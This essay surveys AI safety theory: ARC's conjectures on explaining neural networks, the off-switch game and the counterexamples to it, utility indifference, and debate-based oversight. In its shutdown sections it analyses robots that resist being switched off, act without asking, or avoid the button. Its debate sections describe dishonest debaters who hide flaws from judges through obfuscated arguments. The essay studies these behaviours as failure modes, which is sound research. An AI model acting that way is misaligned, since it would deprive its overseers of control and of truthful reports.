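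The 99% figure allows for circuits whose structure makes the coincidence possible without guaranteeing it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so the expected number of bad outputs is about one, and the probability of none is about 1/e, or 37%. A verifier that accepted all such circuits would be wrong about most of them, but the conjecture allows this because they are a very small share of random circuits.

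### Which failures would matter

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said in advance that it isn't committed to this formulation of its conjecture and would want to revise it if some clever sampling verifier made it trivially true. ARC cares about the informal claim that someone can explain a very surprising property of a circuit by pointing out the circuit's internal structure. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose faith in explaining neural networks and change its research direction, unless it had misstated the conjecture and the conjecture was false for a reason unrelated to explanations. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true in an unsatisfying way than false in an unsatisfying way.

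A promise to revise a conjecture can allow what Lakatos called monster-barring, which is redefining terms to exclude counterexamples. But ARC's revisions so far have left it with more to prove, because each one either removed an easy way to make the conjecture true or chose random circuits for which the coincidence really would be surprising. A revision made after a disproof would deserve more suspicion, and critics could judge it against the informal claim that ARC has stated.

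Commenters found another trivial case, circuits made entirely of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit only if two others are both 1, so these circuits send all zeros to all zeros and never have the property. If the random circuits were all of this kind, a verifier could satisfy both requirements by rejecting every Toffoli circuit and accepting everything else. ARC's suggested distribution avoids this by allowing every reversible gate on three bits.

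An earlier attempt, about graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce, was provable. ARC found that a fast verifier exists, and others extended the result to polygons with more sides. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle and moved on to circuits.

### What a refutation would take

The conjecture is only that some verifier exists, so a single circuit cannot refute it. A refutation has to show that every possible verifier fails. One commenter argued that nobody could prove this, because a proof that an infinite family of circuits has the property could serve as the advice for each circuit in the family. ARC replied that this argument rules out only refutations that exhibit a particular family. A proof could still show that each verifier fails on some circuit without identifying that circuit.

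*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that refuting the conjecture would also show that NP and coNP differ, which most experts, including ARC's researchers, believe but no one has proved. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" does. If the two classes were the same, every circuit with property P would have a short proof that it has P, and a verifier that checked those proofs would satisfy the conjecture as long as P is rare. Showing that NP and coNP differ would also settle one of the most famous open questions in computer science, because it would imply that P ≠ NP (where P is the class of questions a computer can answer quickly, not the property).

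One way around this is to exploit a loophole by showing that more than 1% of random reversible circuits have the property. Hilton thinks that very unlikely, but says ARC would then have to abandon the conjecture, because the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. *Amplifying* closes this loophole by applying the 99% requirement only to circuits that lack the property. It also shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100%, though the verifier may become much slower. Hilton finds the stronger version plausible too, but ARC's researchers have not endorsed the extra assumption. *Amplifying* leans towards the view that the conjecture is false.

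The conjecture is exact but not easy to test, and it may be impossible to prove. ARC suspects that, if true, it is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody may be able to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Progress is therefore most likely to come from a specific verifier that people find convincing without a proof.

### The matching sampling principle

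ARC's other conjecture is closer to its practical aim of estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs is impractical if catastrophes are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe detector that fires only when three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the combined chance by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

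The matching sampling principle says, roughly, that understanding a network's structure lets one do at least as well as sampling. In ARC's first attempt, every type of network has an estimator, a program that estimates the network's average output. For every setting of the network's parameters, there is an explanation about as long as the parameters themselves, and with its help the estimator meets three conditions for every number of samples N:

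- it takes about as long as running the network on N random inputs
- its squared error is no larger than one would expect from averaging those N outputs
- it is mechanistic, meaning that it works by deduction from the network's structure

The loophole is that the explanation can consist of just the average. The estimator can then output that number quickly and with no error, even though nothing has been explained.

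ARC fixed this by giving the network a second input, called the context. The estimator now has to predict the average output for a randomly chosen context, and the explanation can't depend on which context is chosen. If the context has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, too many to list in an explanation the size of any existing network. A ten-bit context has only 1,024 averages, which might all fit, but the principle covers every type of network, so listing the averages can't work in general.

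The repair requires the explanation to be accurate on average over contexts rather than in every context. A context could be a computer program that the network runs, so an explanation that had to be accurate in every context would have to cover the worst program anyone could write, without any information about which program it was. ARC thought that requirement was too strong. With it, the principle might have been false for reasons that have little to do with whether trained networks have explanations.

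Even the repaired principle could be true but useless, because it guarantees that an explanation exists but not that anyone can find it. ARC therefore has a variant called "train and explain", which requires that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes about as long and produces the explanation as training proceeds.

### An undefined word

The principle depends on the term "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Sampling runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, so it already meets the conditions on time and error. If sampling counted as mechanistic, the principle would be trivially true.

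ARC explains "mechanistic" with examples. Suppose a rough argument from a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to produce 1 as well. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to include that reason.

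In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer gives a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. He applies it to estimating an average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to −30, sampling gives an average of −30/1,000, or −0.03. A mechanistic estimator that starts by assuming the scores are evenly split and unrelated gives −30/2³⁰, which is almost zero. This estimator may choose the 1,000 numbers at random. *Competing with sampling* had instead suggested avoiding random sampling as a rule of thumb, though it warned that this wasn't entirely correct.

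The vagueness of "mechanistic" hinders refuting the principle more than confirming it. An estimator that calculates a network's average from its weights, without running the network, is clearly mechanistic. But a refutation would have to prove that no mechanistic estimator matches sampling, and nobody can prove that until the class is defined. A failed estimator doesn't refute the principle either. Winer says that if the assumption about unrelated scores is wrong, some further argument would correct the estimate when given as advice. Defenders of the principle can always give that reply unless someone can specify which advice was available and show that it doesn't help.

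A useful definition of a mechanistic estimator would have to let it run the network on particular inputs but forbid it from generalizing from the results, and nobody has written one. Suppose that only the first ten input bits affect a circuit's output, and that by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so ARC expects the estimator to try the combinations. A definition that banned running the network at all would be exact, but it would forbid this and could make the principle false for an uninteresting reason.

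The summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The principle can't do that while its own statement uses "mechanistic" without defining it.

### Where the conjectures stand

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s list of research posts includes no proof or refutation of either conjecture. The no-coincidence conjecture remains a guiding belief at ARC. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem about finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

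Winer states a more limited form of the matching sampling principle, in which estimators must match sampling on average over random networks of a given type. Random networks have little structure to explain, so this form needs no explanation string, and the loophole of writing down the answer can't arise. But we can conclude much less from it about trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety.

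The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has established one substantial case of the conjecture. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights. Its algorithm tracks how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For a fixed number of layers and a large enough number n of units per layer, it matches the accuracy of sampling about n times faster. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several other random problems.

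The method breaks down as networks get deeper, and the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on it. Contestants may use sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best algorithms to avoid it. If sampling kept winning after a serious effort, it would be evidence against ARC's expectation but wouldn't refute the principle.

Trained networks are even harder. According to the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, matching sampling on one trained model with only 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

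Christiano calls the agenda a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". He divides it into the claims that all computational phenomena have good explanations and that finding them for neural networks is practical. He thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks that if the agenda fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Failure in that time would count mainly against the claim that finding explanations is practical. The claim that they exist could remain unrefuted after any number of failed searches, as could the no-coincidence conjecture.

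## The off-switch game and counterexamples that change an assumption

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues proposed to remove that reason by designing a machine that pursues whatever people want but is unsure what that is. If someone reached for the off switch, the machine would take this as a sign that its plan was bad for people. The intended claim is that a machine uncertain about human preferences will let people switch it off.

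Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the idea into a small model and proved a theorem about it. The theorem is correct, but critics have changed one of its assumptions and shown that the robot then resists shutdown. Whether such a counterexample refutes the scheme depends on whether the authors meant their claim to hold without that assumption.

### Why an uncertain robot waits

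The model belongs to a family of games called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In these games, a human and a robot share the human's utility as their payoff, which is how good the outcome is for her. Only she knows what gives her utility, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. Researchers also use the broader name "assistance games".

In the off-switch game, the robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. It doesn't know U, but it assigns a probability to each possible value. It has three options:

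- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0)

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger. Since this is never less than U and never less than 0, waiting is also at least as good on average:

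> E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. The robot therefore waits even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

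Waiting helps only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the expected value of waiting would lie between those of acting and switching off, so the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of the two.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

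> 0.9 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × 5 × p = 9 − 9.5p

This falls below 8.5 once p exceeds about 5.3%, and from then on the robot prefers to act without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem assumes a rational human, but a later part of their paper studies one who sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their robot defers if it is uncertain enough compared with how often the human errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, a robot without uncertainty won't defer. A human who errs 10% of the time is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an uncertain robot always defers, but Hadfield-Menell and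 colleagues claim only that an appropriate level of uncertainty makes designs safer.

The model also assumes no penalty for asking the human. In the example, waiting gains the robot at most 0.5, so it would act without asking if the penalty for interrupting the human were greater than that.

The paper also misstates a formula in the proof of one corollary, which is that a robot certain of U defers only if the human is rational. The formula's two cases are swapped. If the robot is certain that U is 10 and the human errs half the time, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 10, so waiting loses 5, but the printed formula gives a gain of 5. Someone who formalized the formula as printed could appear to refute the corollary, but swapping the cases back would correct the formula.

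### Robots that are wrong about what people want

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) drops the assumption that the robot's model of human preferences is correct. In his basic game, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which, and she can give the robot orders. In 10% of games, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky option at 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so nothing she tells the robot about her preferences will change its choice. She therefore gets −50 in 5% of games, which lowers her average by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in any other game, so her average is negative whatever she does.

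Carey then adds a shutdown option worth 0. The faulty robot ignores the order to shut down, because it values continuing at 2 or more and takes the order for one of the human's occasional mistakes. If the programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the human can ask for the safe option and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can, and the losses return. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because correctly programmed robots then shut down too.

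A mistaken prior (the probabilities the robot starts with) causes the same trouble in the earlier example. Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10 when it is really worth −5. Waiting appears to be worth 10(1 − p), so the robot acts without waiting if there is any chance that the human errs.

Carey agrees that the theorem applies to a robot whose prior and reward function contain no errors. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers got something wrong. His counterexamples therefore refute the claim that uncertainty about preferences can replace a separate, working off switch, but not the narrower claim that a robot will defer if its uncertainty covers its own possible faults. Carey thinks a CIRL system could include a small, verified shutdown module.

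The smallest repair would be to make the robot account for possible sign errors in its reward function. Suppose the faulty robot assigns a 10% probability to its reward function having the wrong sign, and assumes that the human gives a mistaken shutdown order 1% of the time. If ordered to shut down, it would estimate the value of continuing at about −38 and obey.

But this covers only the errors the designers thought of. Carey considers an existing proposal in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted those orders, and keeps obeying permanently if the predictions were poor. He then imagines a robot whose model treats two different actions as one. It predicts perfectly that the human will choose "the action", passes the check, and from then on always performs the worse of the two. If the better one was shutting down, the robot never shuts down.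 Adding known faults to the prior one at a time is like the exception-barring that Lakatos described, because nobody can tell when the list is complete.

### A robot that has finished learning

*Problem of fully updated deference* raises another objection, which applies even if the robot is uncertain about its goal. The robot defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from watching them, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

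Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot considers three accounts of what people want equally likely. Acting on one of them achieves 10 if that account is correct and 0 otherwise. If people switch the robot off, they will achieve 6 by themselves. Guessing has an expected value of about 3.3, so shutdown is better than guessing. But the robot can expect to achieve almost 10 if it resists shutdown, watches people until it is clear which account is correct, and then acts.

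In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, noting that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. Preventing the robot from learning wouldn't solve the problem. If it thinks that human behaviour reveals nothing about its goal, it has no reason to defer to people. And if it can't reduce its uncertainty further, it will maximize the average value across the goals it still considers possible, much as if it had a fixed goal.

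*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach. Russell's best reply is that the robot can treat "keep observing" as an action and propose it. A rational human will allow it if it is harmless. If she refuses, observing must do some harm that the robot didn't know about, such as blocking a railway line. The theorem therefore covers the extra option, and asking permission to keep observing is at least as good as disabling the switch in order to keep observing.

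This reply works if the human's decisions are good by the standard of the robot's goal. Yudkowsky worries that the robot will end up with the wrong goal, in which case her attempts to stop it will look like mistakes. Russell answered that the robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better one a probability of zero. If the prior ruled out the exact truth but allowed something 0.1% worse, people would probably still do far better than they could unaided. Yudkowsky replied that the robot will stop learning once more evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it isn't certain, and he expects any rule that people know how to write to leave it far from human values at that point.

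An older example illustrates his concern. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that is certain it should maximize people's internal satisfaction but unsure how. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

Full updating on its own refutes the claim that uncertainty gives people lasting control. It doesn't show that losing control would leave them worse off, because a robot that had correctly learned what they want would do it. The harm comes from the robot having a wrong goal, so this objection depends on the same assumption that Carey changed. It is still disputed whether anyone can write a prior broad enough to include what people really want.

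Russell is right that this may be much easier than writing down human values directly. He compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a correct algorithm is far easier than guessing the answer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games, and reports that it helped effectively in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This result weakens the complaint that nobody knows how to build such systems, though goals in Minecraft are much easier to specify than human values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to optimize a human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

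### Humans who know less than the robot

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption. Russell is one of the authors. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. She knows which, but the robot doesn't. The robot has code that works only on the older version or only on the newer one, and it knows which, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

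| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The robot then bypasses the switch in half the cases, even though the human is perfectly rational and the robot has the right goal.

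This is a clear counterexample to the claim that such a robot always defers to a rational human. The human gains from the robot's independence, so it isn't an example of harm. A simple repair is to let the robot tell her which code it has. She could then make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer if it can tell the human everything it has observed.

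However, a very capable AI system may know far more than it could ever explain, so it may be able to communicate only part of what it knows. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the robot defers less often when the human has more information, when the robot has less, or when the two can communicate through a limited channel. The repair therefore works for the file example, but designers can't assume that more communication will always lead to more deference.

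### Misleading answers

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) returns to human error with the example of a robot assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If her answers are always accurate, asking first is worth 40.5. If they are wrong with probability p, asking is worth 40.5 − 41p, so the robot books without asking if p exceeds about 1.2%.

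The threshold was 5.3% in the earlier example, although in both cases the robot is 90% sure that the action is good and gains 0.5 from accurate answers. Mistakes do more harm here because the hotel is worth more to Alice when she wants it. In general, let G be the value of the good cases and L the loss in the bad ones, each weighted by its probability. The robot acts without asking when the error rate is above L/(G + L). As the robot becomes more confident, L approaches 0 and so does the threshold. For any error rate above zero, some prior will therefore make the robot bypass the human.

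With an error rate of 2%, the robot would be willing to hear Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that wanting information from people is different from deferring to them. He adds that some robots might not even want the information. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real system could at best approximate it.

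Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that deference depends on how often people err. Neth shows that when people's answers are misleading, whether the robot defers depends on its prior about human preferences. This undermines the reason for the scheme, since designers hoped that uncertainty would spare them from having to specify those preferences correctly. It also refutes the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference. The guarantee matters because Russell has presented the result as a step towards "provably beneficial" AI. Neth accepts that a robot might still defer most of the time, but he doubts that exceptions would be rare and thinks even one could be serious if the action were irreversible. His case does not refute the broader idea that machines should keep learning what people want.

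### Rewarding the robot for waiting

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids these problems by rewarding deference directly. His robot maximizes a weighted sum of five objectives:

1. Deference, which scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
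5. Doing its task.

The weights are α₁ to α₅, from largest to smallest, and B is the largest absolute value that the task's utility can have. Waiting instead of acting gains 2α₁ on the deference objective. The robot could lose at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on truthfulness, caution and the task combined. The theorem assumes that 2α₁ is larger than this loss, so in a single round the robot always waits.

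This argument doesn't depend on what the human is like or what either side knows, so Carey's faulty reward function, Neth's misleading answers and the file example don't refute it, as long as the programmers have implemented the deference objective correctly. But the argument is robust because the objective rewards the behaviour that the theorem then predicts. Nayebi also proves that a robot can meet the shutdown requirements and still leave the human worse off on average. To rule this out, he assumes that she is vigilant and switches the robot off whenever its action would be worse for her than shutdown. His guarantee that the robot benefits her therefore depends on her good judgment, unlike his guarantee that it defers to her.

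A robot that always waits could also give users too many requests to read, as the toy approval scheme did. In his talk slides, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) concedes that constant waiting isn't always good for users and suggests training a classifier to exempt some actions. A mistake by the classifier could then let a harmful action through.

Researchers also disagree about the requirements themselves. Nayebi penalizes a robot for switching itself off, in line with the usual rule that a robot should not cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that rule, because an AI may be right to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

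A more general objection to ranked objectives is that, in an uncertain world, almost any choice slightly changes how well the top objective will be met, so an agent that puts it first may never consider the others. The defence is that Nayebi's safety objectives are tests of a single step. Waiting fully satisfies the deference objective whatever happens next, which leaves the robot free to consider the other objectives.

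That is a good defence of the single-round theorem, but it is less convincing over many rounds, where the robot maximizes a total that includes future scores for deference. A score t rounds ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is large, the robot might gain by disobeying once to avoid shutdown and then collecting the deference reward in every later round. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) favours utilities in which no amount of a lower objective can outweigh a higher one, but even such a strict ranking wouldn't prevent this, because the robot is trading deference now for deference later.

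Nayebi's multi-round theorem rules this out with an assumption about margins. Each of three safety margins must be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for caution is at most α₄. But M is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The assumption can therefore hold only if

> 2γ/(1 − γ) < 1/4, which means γ < 1/9

The theorem as written requires γ to be below 1/9 whatever the weights, so a reward two rounds away would count for less than 1/81 as much as an immediate one. Nayebi suggests increasing the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but no choice of weights can lift this bound, and the theorem guarantees nothing for a robot that plans further ahead. A better proof might need smaller margins, so this is a fault in the formal guarantee and not yet a counterexample to the design.

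### Counterexamples to utility indifference

An older approach is to make the AI indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that wanted to survive would try to take control of the detonator or the person, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the AI should want to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself.

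Armstrong also co-wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares and two others. The paper begins by listing five requirements. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. If no one presses the button, it should pursue its normal goal.

The first scheme considered gives the AI a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses the off switch. This provably fails if the reward is too low or too high. Suppose the AI's normal goal is worth 10, there is a 50% chance that someone presses the switch, and the AI can change that chance to 10% or 90% by giving up 1 from the value of its normal goal.

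| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Only the middle reward removes both incentives. Utility indifference generalizes this by adjusting the reward for each action so that a press is worth as much, on average, as no press.

As a side effect, the adjustment makes the AI rank its actions entirely by how well things go when nobody presses the button. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, so its score is 5. If the AI arranges for someone to press the button whenever the plan fails, the cases without a press are all successes, and the score rises to 10. The AI therefore has an incentive to cause its own shutdown, which breaks the third requirement. It also has no reason to make sure that the agents it builds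 obey shutdown commands, since those commands matter only after a press, and this breaks the fourth requirement.

Soares and colleagues reported that none of their proposals met all five requirements and called the problem "wide-open". Holtman later attempted a repair in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019).

These counterexamples refute utility indifference as a solution to the shutdown problem, with much less argument than the off-switch game requires. Before testing their own solution, the authors had written down what a solution must do, so nobody had to work out what they meant. Russell and Yudkowsky had no such agreed list. They could both accept the theorem and still disagree about whether the scheme has failed or succeeded when a robot learns what people want and then stops deferring.

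## AI safety via debate: a true theorem and a failing scheme

A scheme can also fail while the theorem about it remains true. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a game. Two systems see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries to win. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

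"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the debate by checking that one fact, without learning everything about both places.

### The PSPACE theorem

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom debate gives the right answer, provided both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. One example is whether a given player wins a turn-limited game of Go. A polynomial-time judge is one whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

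The proof uses a textbook result that turns any PSPACE problem into a question about a game:

> there is a move x₁ such that for every reply x₂ there is a move x₃ such that … the test H accepts

The judge can run H quickly, and the number of moves grows only polynomially. Alice argues for "yes" and makes the "there is" moves, while Bob makes the "for every" moves. The possible debates form a tree that branches at each move, and H determines the winner at the end of each path. Working backwards from these endings, we count a position where Alice moves as a win for her if at least one branch is, and a position where Bob moves as a win for her only if every branch is. The answer is "yes" exactly when the starting position is a win for Alice. With 30 yes-or-no moves, the tree has more than a billion endings, but the judge follows one path and runs H once.

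Counting primes shows how much computation debate can require of the debaters. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says 78,499. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and since her two numbers must add up to her total, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. But Bob can point to the wrong half only if he can count primes himself. That is easy below a million, but for n-bit numbers the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps. The theorem doesn't account for this computation because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

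Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They took it as a sign that the human judge need not limit a well-supervised system. In their one small experiment, two agents revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, but a six-pixel debate is too short for a long argument.

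### Flaws that neither debater can find

Two years later, in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people acted as debaters and judges on physics questions. They fixed several problems, such as debaters dodging questions, but could not fix what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong.

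A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater says that it has no factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that errors in a claim about factoring are unusually hard to find.

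They also give a more general recipe. A debater defending a false statement F picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can then split each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

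If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a single random check finds the flaw one time in 1,000, and 100 checks of different steps find it one time in ten. A judge who initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and who finds no flaw in 100 steps, should still give a 47% chance that there is one. To have an even chance of finding it, the judge has to check 500 steps. The honest debater can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about an equally long argument that is sound.

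The obfuscated argument is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the theorem assumes optimal play and Bob does not play optimally here. With unlimited computing power, he would know whether A is true and would identify the false step immediately.

Barnes and Christiano still counted obfuscated arguments against the scheme, because nobody had expected debaters with unlimited computing power. The hope was that an AI system's own concepts would let it find the weak point in an argument far too large for anyone to read. But an expert may know an answer for reasons unlike any argument a layperson could follow, and that knowledge then doesn't help the expert find the flaw in such an argument. The problem was not confined to cryptography, since Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. If the debaters are limited to polynomial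 time, debate can settle only the questions in a class called MA, rather than all of PSPACE. In MA, one party writes out a complete argument and the judge checks it quickly using random choices.

The authors' intent is in little doubt, because Christiano co-wrote both papers. The scheme was meant to let people learn what real AI systems know, and those systems have limited computing power. Obfuscated arguments therefore refute the hope that debate could verify any answer that has an argument whose steps people can understand, however long the argument is. They don't refute it for short arguments, or for long ones whose conclusions would still hold if a few steps were wrong.

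### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may compute for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

The drawback is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. If Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob can check them all and show the judge the false one, so the judge still checks only one step. An obfuscated argument no longer works, because it is either short enough for Bob to read through or too long for Alice to finish writing. To defend her claim about RSA-2048, for instance, she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

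These protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly, a case the 2018 paper left open. In a simulation with random noise, a dishonest debater could choose noise that looks plausible at every step but leads to an extremely unlikely result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized their main theorem for this case in Lean.

It is still an open question how to supervise a system that knows an answer but can't justify it in an argument short enough to write down. A reader of *Debate update* had suggested a similar rule, in which both debaters write full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but doesn't get beyond MA. Brown-Cohen and colleagues repaired the theorem by turning the failed assumption into an explicit limit, but they gave up the long arguments that had made debate attractive.

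### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to recover some of those arguments. Alice, the prover, again splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his number is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question a human can answer. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, but only if she has named its direction correctly.

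Suppose Alice gets her 1,000 steps by splitting a false claim into ten parts, each part into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten again. Neither debater knows where the flaw is. Bob gives each of the first ten parts a 10% chance of being false. Alice most likely picks one that is true. Bob then gives each of its parts a 1% chance of being false, and at the last level 0.1%. When the human confirms the final step, Bob is off by a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing.

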